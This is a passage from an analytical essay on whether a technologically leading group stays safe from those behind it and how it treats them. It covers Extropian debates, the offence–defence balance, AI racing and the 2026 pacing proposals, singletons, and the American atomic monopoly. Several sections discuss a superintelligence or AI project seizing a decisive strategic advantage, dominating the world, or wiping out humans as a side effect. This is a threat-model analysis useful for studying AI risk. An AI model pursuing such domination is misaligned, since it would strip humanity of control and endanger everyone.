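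This comparison omits the value of what the people left behind own. Suppose that removing them would cost the leader 10 and gain it land and materials worth 4, so it leaves them alone. If better weapons reduce the cost to 3, removing them becomes profitable, even though the leader is no more hostile than before. Sandberg left open whether the most advanced beings would have to struggle for resources in the solar system.

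Leitl saw no way for biological beings to survive even halfway through a "Darwinian Singularity", one governed by competition for survival. Sandberg replied that posthumans might prefer asteroids to Earth, though he said nobody could yet estimate what would happen. Moving into space would reduce competition for as long as the leading group found enough resources there.

Yudkowsky argued that the vast resources beyond Earth do not make Earth safe. A civilisation that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with collectors. Earth intercepts only about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap in the collectors to keep Earth lit would give up very little energy. He compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that does not give him a reason to pay.

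In this example, sparing others takes effort, which is the reverse of what Sandberg assumed. A leader building a complete shell of collectors would kill everyone on Earth without attacking them, unless it went out of its way to spare them. Leitl had described something similar in his first reply to Hughes. He called the successors "incomprehensible" rather than criminal, and asked whether Hughes felt like a monster because life had made self-copying clays impossible.

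Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, was more hopeful. He wrote that the least technologically advanced peoples already live beside a society that seems to them to have passed through a singularity long ago, and concluded that people would probably come through the next one largely unharmed. But he considered only the peoples "still on the planet", which leaves out any that did not survive.

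Yudkowsky's argument applies to a leader that cares nothing for those behind. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected that he had not answered Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who thinks superintelligences might care about people a little. If they did, the size of the solar system would matter after all, because leaving Earth its sunlight would be such a small sacrifice that even slight concern might justify it. An enhanced human group would probably care somewhat about its relatives and former neighbours, though it might also hate some of them.

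Yudkowsky had been far more optimistic in December 2001, when he posted *One humanity, all in the same boat* to the Extropians list after months of what he saw as xenophobia there (Yudkowsky, 2001). He rejected the idea that the singularity was a race in which "the slow runners are forced out". If the whole world was worth a quadrillion dollars and an egalitarian superintelligence created a thousand times as much, he argued, nobody would care who had been rich before. He thought it would also hardly matter who had an IQ of 130 and who had 90 if both could soon reach 180 by cooperating.

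This follows only if the superintelligence shares what it creates. If its owner kept the quintillion, the gap would be a thousand times the world's previous wealth. Yudkowsky assumed an egalitarian leader, so his two essays are more consistent than they look, because in both, what happens to the weak depends on what the strong care about.

### Many players

Weaker players don't have to rely on the leader's goodwill if they can stop it together. Sandberg suggested that they could restrain it by forming an alliance. He guessed that power in 1998 already followed a curve with a long tail of very advanced players. Whether an alliance could restrain the leader depends on how fast the leader grows.

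Suppose that ten players have capabilities of 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10, so the nine weaker players have 450 between them. If everyone doubles at the same rate, the others always have four and a half times as much as the leader. But if the leader doubles every period and the others double every two periods, the leader has 1,600 after four periods and the others have 1,800. After five, the leader has 3,200 and the others have about 2,550. The leader is then stronger than all the others combined, even though nobody has made a sudden jump and the other nine are still spread across the lower levels.

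Adding up capabilities in this way also overstates the coalition's strength. A thousand ordinary chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster, and a superior plan or weapon might similarly defeat many weaker opponents. Each member would prefer that the others take the risks of opposing the leader. The second and third strongest groups might do better by joining the leader in return for a share of its gains.

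A single advance that others cannot quickly copy would break the continuum faster. Sandberg's example was "workable brainwashing nanites", microscopic machines that could change people's minds. Randall thought a single decisive advance was likely, but neither he nor Sandberg had much evidence about which technologies were possible. Sandberg also wondered whether espionage might become so good that nobody could prepare a jump in secret.

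Even an unbroken continuum doesn't rule out war, though it makes domination harder. A coalition strong enough to restrain the leader is also strong enough to attack it, and the commitment problem gives the coalition a reason to attack before the leader outgrows it.

### Shared law

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that unequal groups could live together under the same law even if they had very different values. When he asked his students what kind of robots they would like in the future, most wanted weak, vulnerable ones that would stay below humans in status. Two dozen experts at a workshop were willing to accept very capable robots but mostly agreed that it was very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought shared law mattered more. Someone who had to move abroad, he reasoned, would look for a country where they could prosper without fear of robbery or murder,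 and would pay little attention to surveys of what its people believed.

He compared the choice people would face once robots were vastly more capable than them to picking a country for retirement. Humans would no longer have much work to sell, so they would mainly need the robots to respect their property. Even a small share of such a rich economy would buy a comfortable life. Living off property would also deal with Barnett's problem, at least for people who owned land or stock when their wages collapsed.

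Hanson did not think differences in values were a new danger. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned that AI might destroy what people care about unless someone programmed it to preserve those things. Hanson replied in a 2012 comment that younger generations have always gained new powers and different values, and that faster change sharpens the resulting conflicts with their elders, whether the descendants are machines or people. He called those who would slow progress until they could fix their successors' values "value totalitarians". He was wary of the power they would need to stop every other team, though he thought their approach deserved consideration.

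One reader answered Hanson's comparison with retirement by saying that people have not usually had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Young workers also have a reason to respect the savings of the old, because they will need the same protection later. A leader that keeps pulling ahead never expects to be among the weak, so the comparison holds only if the strong have some other reason to obey the law.

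He hinted at a reason for robots not to rob humans when he wrote that they should use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" and with humans. Robbing humans would weaken the rules that protect the robots from one another. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this argument for superintelligent AIs. It proposes giving them legal rights, including ownership of the computing power they need to exist, and predicts that they would keep the agreement partly because it protects them from each other.

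The strong can still single out one group. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of its victims, often rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The confiscations damaged trade well beyond their targets, as Hanson's argument would predict, but this did not stop the Inquisition. Emmer thought even the king and the nobles could do little about it.

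Another, more general objection is that law binds the strong only while they need it. Realist scholars of international relations say this of states, which have no world government to punish them. Salib and Goldstein answered that people inside a country do not live in that kind of anarchy. Police officers, judges and company managers usually follow the written law, so changing the law changes what they do.

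They also pointed out that law can help each side predict the other. In their model, fighting remains a stable outcome even when trade is worth more, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should attack once it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. If trade is worth 14,000, it should attack only when it is at least 90 percent sure. Granting the other side rights, and honouring them in many small deals, gives it evidence of peaceful intentions.

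But a court can enforce those small deals only while it exists. Salib and Goldstein recognised that a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the courts along with the loser. A commenter on Hanson's essay argued from history that fair markets had existed only when people managed to stop the most powerful from cheating, and that this would work again only if AIs were numerous and competed with one another. In the example of the ten players, the leader may need the law's protection after four periods, when the others together could still defeat it, but no longer needs it after five.

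## Speeding ahead to safety

Suppose the leader has reached a safe region. Those behind may still resent it, but they would lose something by attacking and gain nothing. The leader has no reason to fear them, so it loses its main motive for disarming or killing them. Neither side has to trust the other, and nobody has to enforce a promise. This situation matches the commitment problem example that ended in peace, where those behind never had much chance of winning a war.

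For this to work, several things must be true:

1. A safe region exists.
2. The leader can recognise it in advance.
3. The leader gets there before others act against it.
4. Those behind, who learn from the leader, do not acquire the means to hurt it along the way.
5. The leader's haste does not cause a disaster of its own.

Sandberg called this course completely stable even though he doubted the second condition, especially since others would be learning from the leader. He thought goodwill could not remove the danger of terrorism however large the gap, and if no lead can remove it either, no gap is safe. His conclusion makes most sense as a claim about already having a safe lead, because he gave no reason to think that gaining one is safe or that any lead would be large enough.

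The safety is also one-sided, since the leader may still attack those behind for their land or energy.

### Whether shields can catch up

Sandberg thought that defence was falling behind attack, and suggested asking under what circumstances this could change. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) gave a partial answer in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. They asked how it changes when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion.

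Growth on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for one division, and an attacker has to outnumber the defenders by more than two to one at a crossing to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has one division, the defender has 0.1 of a division at each crossing, and the attacker loses 0.2 of a division and gets 0.8 through. If each side has three, the defender has 0.3 of a division at each crossing. The attacker sends a full division to each of three crossings, loses 0.6 of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through in total. If each side has five, the defender has half a division at every crossing, which is just enough to stop a full one, so nobody gets through.

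Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not discovered, which security specialists call zero days. In the simplest version of the model, both sides search at random. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero days. For a system with 100 flaws, this gives:

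| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days for an attacker who searches equally hard | Zero days for an attacker who searches a tenth as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes a leader that puts ten times as much effort into security as its enemies put into attacks. This closes only nine tenths of the openings. If the leader has found half the flaws, its weak enemy still holds 2.5 zero days. A defender with no lead would do better by finding 98 of the 100 flaws. In this model, a defender becomes safe by finding nearly all the flaws, and being ahead helps mainly because the leader has the resources to do so sooner.

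Growth in the leader's systems can also reduce the share of flaws it finds. If those systems become ten times as large and everyone searches ten times as hard, there are 1,000 flaws, the leader finds 500, and the weak enemy finds 50, of which 25 are zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated search would decisively favour defenders only if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

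Missile defence probably never reaches the point where growth helps the defender, because interceptors get in one another's way and nobody can surround a ship with a solid wall of them. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every missile. On average, one missile out of 100 gets through, or ten out of 1,000. To bring the ten back to one, the defender has to fire three interceptors at each missile. A larger relative lead therefore does make the defender safer in this case, though even one missile may be too many if it carries a nuclear warhead.

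Defenders benefit from growth in the long run if they can eventually cover every point of attack and if full cover at a point is enough to stop an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defence against swarms of drones might meet these conditions, but they left pathogens and most kinds of terrorism for later work. They also observed that technology sometimes creates a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks. A leading group that is safe from every existing weapon would then have new points to cover, most of them undefended.

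Conditions may also get worse before they get better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage. A moderate advantage for offence is worst, because the states then need large arsenals to deter attacks, and the wars that still break out are large. If attack is much easier than defence today, the world would have to pass through this worst case on the way to safety.

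### Weapons without a shield

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and at settling disputes with one another. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

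In Bostrom's main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He found it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that would be over 8,000 attackers. A leader could not deter or bargain with them, and would have to stop each one.

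Bostrom noted that a vulnerability of this kind can close if somebody invents an affordable protection. If no protection is possible, and destruction keeps its advantage even when technology has advanced as far as it can, the world remains vulnerable permanently and a leader would never reach a safe region. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

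Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thought people would probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures with which a small group could do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what else exists at the time. A pathogen that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is immune, and the danger from long-range missiles depends on whether an effective shield comes before or after many states have them. But some recipes may be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. Nielsen considered a cheap method of making a large black hole on Earth implausible, but he took self-copying machines that consume their surroundings more seriously, because the first living things spread across the planet in much the same way.

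The order in which weapons and shields arrive makes Sandberg's worry about others learning from the leader more precise. Suppose those behind copy each of the leader's weapons five years after it appears. A leader that needs three years to develop a shield against a new weapon is always protected in time, but one that needs seven is exposed for two years after each weapon spreads. The leader therefore needs shields only against what it could build five years ago, not everything it can build today. Speeding up weapons research alone makes its position worse, since its enemies will eventually have those weapons too. Bostrom recommended delaying dangerous technologies and hurrying protective ones. For a leader, this means developing a shield against each weapon before others can copy the weapon.

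The leading group's vulnerabilities depend partly on whether its members are biological or digital. Minds running on computers could not catch a disease, but they could lose their power supply. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg told Rob Wiblin that he had calculated that solar panels and very efficient computers covering part of the Sahara could run all of humanity in this form. The area to defend would be small, but an attack on it could threaten everyone.

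Even a leader that is safe may find it hard to know that it is. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Yet he predicted, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen concluded that such a weapon seems obviously impossible to anyone who doesn't know the physics behind it. Even a careful leader listing every threat to itself in 1930 would have left out the bomb. A leader can test its defenses against known weapons but can only guess at unknown ones.

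### Software in 2026

Software security provides a rough check on these models, because AI has quickly increased the effort that goes into finding flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited remained at only about 1.4 percent.

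The share of discovered flaws that attackers exploited held steady, which is good news. But 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with roughly 700 if the same share applied to the 2025 total. The figure also leaves out any flaw that someone exploited unnoticed or that a government is keeping for later.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that the company fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. So a very rich defender can turn faster discovery into faster repair, but many other organisations have not managed this. In April, the AI company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Anthropic's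 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that VulnCheck counted about 5,080 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217, or roughly 4 percent, were marked as fixed.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw counts as closed once the defender has found it. If only repaired flaws count, the defenders in Anthropic's programme had closed very few, though some of the reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on. Microsoft's record is more encouraging, but neither case shows that defenders are close to finding and fixing nearly all flaws. A leader could concentrate on the software it depends on most, but others write and maintain much of that software.

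### Escape into space

If the leader can't build a good enough shield, distance may protect it instead. In the interview with Wiblin, Sandberg pointed out that a missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target months to move. A civilisation that spreads out far enough is therefore very hard to hit. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, and lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. He concluded that "war looks unlikely on some size scales but not on others". Better spacecraft might later bring whole solar systems within easy reach of an attacker. He expected peace on the very largest scales, because the expansion of the universe carries civilisations so far apart that not even a signal can pass between them.

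Moving out of the way works for a spacecraft or a small habitat, but not for a city on Mars. To reach a safer place, the leader would also have to pass through Earth orbit, the most dangerous place on Sandberg's list. Those behind could see its ships and supplies gathering there and would know they were about to lose their last chance to strike.

The rest of humanity would have a reason to stop the group from leaving. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would endanger the people on Earth, and that humanity should give up colonising Mars and the asteroids for at least the next several centuries. One of his concerns was that settlers could use asteroids as weapons. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, he noted that essentially the same technology could push an asteroid away from Earth or aim one at it. NASA tested deflection in September 2022,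 when it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.

Deudney took the idea of the weapon from a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, who proposed a captured asteroid as the ultimate deterrent. They calculated that one between 2 and 8 kilometres across would strike with an energy of several million megatons and leave a crater 30 to 80 kilometres wide. They also thought the attacker might escape retaliation, because the victims would find it hard to tell the attack from a natural catastrophe.

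A critique of Deudney's *Dark Skies* in The Space Review argued that asteroids are far worse weapons than nuclear bombs and much harder to use than he suggested. It also faulted him for never comparing the dangers of settling space with those of staying on Earth. The first objection is convincing for states that already have nuclear missiles. It matters less for a group that has left Earth and has asteroids nearby, though such a group could presumably build nuclear weapons too. With either weapon, the group could move about and hide while the people on Earth could not, so leaving may make the leading group safer by making everyone else less safe.

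The leader might also create new enemies by spreading into space. The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile Torres) wrote in Nautilus in 2018 that humanity's risk of annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall" once it had colonised the universe. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the fuller argument Torres made in a journal article that year. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common government would fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres saw no way to establish such a government across space. Isolated settlements would evolve or engineer themselves into different species with different emotions. They would be too far apart to share institutions, and their weapons would be so powerful that deterrence might fail.

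The blog's author replied that isolation should make conflict less likely, since Hobbes's trap requires people to compete for the same resources and to have a threatening rival within reach. He asked why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. One answer is that the neighbours may be growing. A settlement at that distance sees its neighbour as it was 200 years ago. If the neighbour doubles its strength every 20 years, it is already about a thousand times stronger than it looks. But the same delay makes attacking the neighbour a poor idea. Even a weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light would take another 200 years to arrive, and by then the target would have grown another thousandfold.

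In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accused Torres of treating very different distances alike. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, a delay he considered trivial. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, comparable to the delays in ancient empires. He argued that Torres's fears about shared institutions begin to apply only across a galaxy, where signals take much longer. Torres had also mentioned "galaxy-destroying" weapons, which could mean weapons able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way. Ćirković calculated that such a weapon would require converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy, and that scattering the stars would take tens of millions of years or longer.

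His reply is stronger on the physics of distance than on motives. He expected minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to stop being aggressive, but Fearon's commitment problem requires only that two sides expect their relative strength to change. Settlements within the solar system would be close enough to share courts and a police force, but also close enough to reach one another with weapons in months. A leader that relied on distance alone for protection would have to go to other stars, and those who went on ahead might become another leading edge that left it behind.

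### Using a lead to be careful

Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom regarded it as lucky that the error was in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

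He then asked what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance of ending life on Earth and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They might have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If they thought that a ten-year delay would give Germany a 20 percent chance of a monopoly on the bomb, and that a German monopoly would be a tenth as bad as the end of life on Earth, waiting would look twice as bad as testing. If they had been sure that nobody else could finish within ten years, they would have had no reason to take the risk.

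The best argument for getting far ahead is that a large lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to begin automating AI research, which would make capabilities rise extremely fast. If the United States and China were level at that point, either would fall behind if it stopped to check whether its systems were safe. A country with a lead of a year or two could spend several months of it on safety and still finish first. He also wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets far more closely, because theft could wipe out the lead.

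A lead improves safety only if the laboratory that holds it is willing to give some of it up. A laboratory two years ahead can stop for six months and remain eighteen months ahead. It may then face the same choice again with a smaller lead and a more dangerous system. Its rivals may also have no way of knowing that it has stopped, and so no reason to slow down. Building the lead speeds up everyone trying to keep pace, and can bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to make them safe.

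Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a broader case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argued that people who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a losing rival would have strong reason to sabotage the leader or go to war before the leader finished. A race would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system, and it would give a few people so much power that liberal democracy might not survive. They therefore called the race self-defeating.

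They also disputed the idea that states are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They thought states were in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Suppose, for example, that two states value mutual restraint at 4, a race between them at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing alone and winning is worth 5, both should race. Now suppose the winner has a 40 percent chance of losing control of its system, and that this outcome is worth 0. Racing alone is then worth only 3, and each state does better by holding back if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will too.

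Much therefore depends on how dangerous each government believes superintelligence to be. In this example, a government that put the chance of losing control below 20 percent would prefer to race even if it were certain that the other side would hold back. One such government is enough to break the agreement. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who accept that the danger is large but want to race anyway.

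By 2026 some of the people leading AI development were asking for help to slow it down. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November, Amodei (2026) set out a detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause but wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

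Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These steps use part of a lead to improve safety, as Aschenbrenner had recommended, but the effect may be small. The forecasting group AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay.

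A company that stops for much longer alone may lose the lead to a less careful one, which is a good reason to want a law that slows everyone. Such a law might also protect the companies already in front. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than small ones, but a required wait before using a new model would most hold back whoever has the strongest model. Under an American law, developers in other countries could still use the wait to catch up, unless their own governments imposed one too.

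## Keeping control over those behind

A leader that cannot make itself safe may try to limit what others can build or do. The mildest way is to refuse to sell them the machines, materials or knowledge that a certain technology requires. A leader can go further and police dangerous technology, using inspectors or surveillance to find forbidden work anywhere in the world and force to stop it if necessary. The most extreme step is to rule the others outright, which also means deciding matters that have little to do with weapons, such as taxes and borders.

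Denying people the inputs for weapons takes the least effort, but it only delays those who can eventually make the inputs themselves. Policing can stop them for good if the leader can see what they are doing and reach them in time. Ruling them outright makes both easier, but it gives everyone a reason to resist, including people who never wanted the weapons.

### One authority for everyone

A leader that completely succeeded in keeping control would become a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A government of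 the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton need not interfere much. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent one might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and remain almost undetectable in daily life. The definition depends on what the authority could do, so one that only polices weapons is still a singleton if nobody could stop it from also raising taxes or moving borders.

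Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that many independent powers cannot. In an arms race, each state has to match the other's spending, although both would be better off if both stopped. An authority above them could make them stop, and could enforce the kind of deal that fails in Fearon's model because nobody can make the leader keep its promise. Sandberg pointed out that goodwill cannot rule out a lunatic with a homemade weapon, but an authority with inspectors everywhere might find such a person.

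Some of these benefits disappear if the leader itself becomes the authority. It could still stop other states from arming and search for terrorists, but nobody could enforce its promises to those behind, so they would still have a reason to attack before it took control. Bostrom recognised that creating a singleton by force would be risky while its opponents had significant power. He also thought that a singleton set up in advance could prevent any one group from gaining a decisive lead and using it to harm everyone else. That is an argument for an authority that many countries create together, which is much harder to create than one that a leader imposes.

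Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. International organisations have grown over the same period, but none can overrule a great power.

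### What it takes to dominate

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. He thought a single AI project was most likely to gain one if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, because a project a few months ahead would then finish this change before the next project began it. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project might gain such an advantage even if the change were slower. If research speeds up tenfold, a rival one year behind is missing progress that would once have taken ten years.

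The lead would still have to be enormous. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), readers considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. One argued that the team would not need more than half of the world's output if it could overpower, say, all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that if the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a company's property than to be conquered by it. But he allowed that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research capacity abruptly became the most important form of wealth.

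In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought that nothing could make up for a country falling behind in superintelligence. He accepted that a country behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere.

Sandberg had set out a stricter test in September 1998, in his contribution to the discussion of the singularity that Hanson organised. He listed four conditions that a technology must meet to be dominant:

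1. No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
2. Its owner is so far ahead that it can prevent anyone else from developing the same technology or a competing one.
3. The owner can detect attempts to do so.
4. The owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate others, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Sandberg thought the United States had been unable to control the development of nuclear weapons worldwide. He expected the first developer of superintelligence or nanotechnology to have the same problem, because earlier research, prototypes and competing groups would already exist.

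### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Even with sole possession of a weapon that could destroy a city, it had trouble with every one of Sandberg's conditions.

In the late 1940s the United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, but it could not have governed the country afterwards. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the number of American warheads at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences, usually without fighter escorts or detailed information about the targets. In 1949 American military planners studied an attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the first strikes could kill as many as 2.7 million people, but did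 not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the population.

The United States also could not keep others from building a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows that this advice had little effect. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it, and called the comparison "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Yet Groves had supported the release of an official account of how the project worked, a few days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000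 copies. Groves later cut a passage about an unexpected problem in the reactors, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

American intelligence also failed to predict how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. A CIA history notes that a report circulated on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr (2009) describes another paper that repeated this estimate three weeks after the test. The United States did detect the explosion. On 3 September an air force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust. It was the 112th alert from the detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The government could learn from such a system that its monopoly had ended, but a leader that wants to prevent a rival bomb has to find the reactor years earlier. Burr adds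 that Soviet spying on the American project had saved Stalin a year or two.

The United States was not willing to use its atomic bombs to dominate the world. Some people proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bombs, but the United States instead tried to place atomic energy under international control.

A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had a group of experts draft a plan in early 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the experts. They thought inspectors could not watch national atomic programmes closely enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would have an overwhelming advantage if the arrangement collapsed. President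 Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate at the United Nations, and Baruch made the plan tougher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different one:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs all of them | The authority runs dangerous plants, but private companies can mine and refine | States keep them |
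| American bombs | The United States hands them over in stages | The United States gives them up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishment for breaking the rules | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each state punishes under its own laws, and the veto remains |

OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that Acheson and Lilienthal's group left out punishments to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on punishments and also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect a violator.

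The order of the steps was a larger problem than the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs. The Americans could then have withdrawn with valuable information about Soviet uranium, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan would instead have required the United States to destroy its arsenal first and then trust that nobody was secretly building another.

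An even more basic obstacle, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, was that inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country at all. Lighter inspections would have been easier for him to accept but could have missed a secret programme.

Soviet archives suggest that a fairer plan would also have failed. According to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Privately, Molotov saw that the Soviet position looked weak because it did not cover verification, and Stalin let him add a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council, where the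 Soviet Union had a veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the threat of a Soviet veto stopped the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

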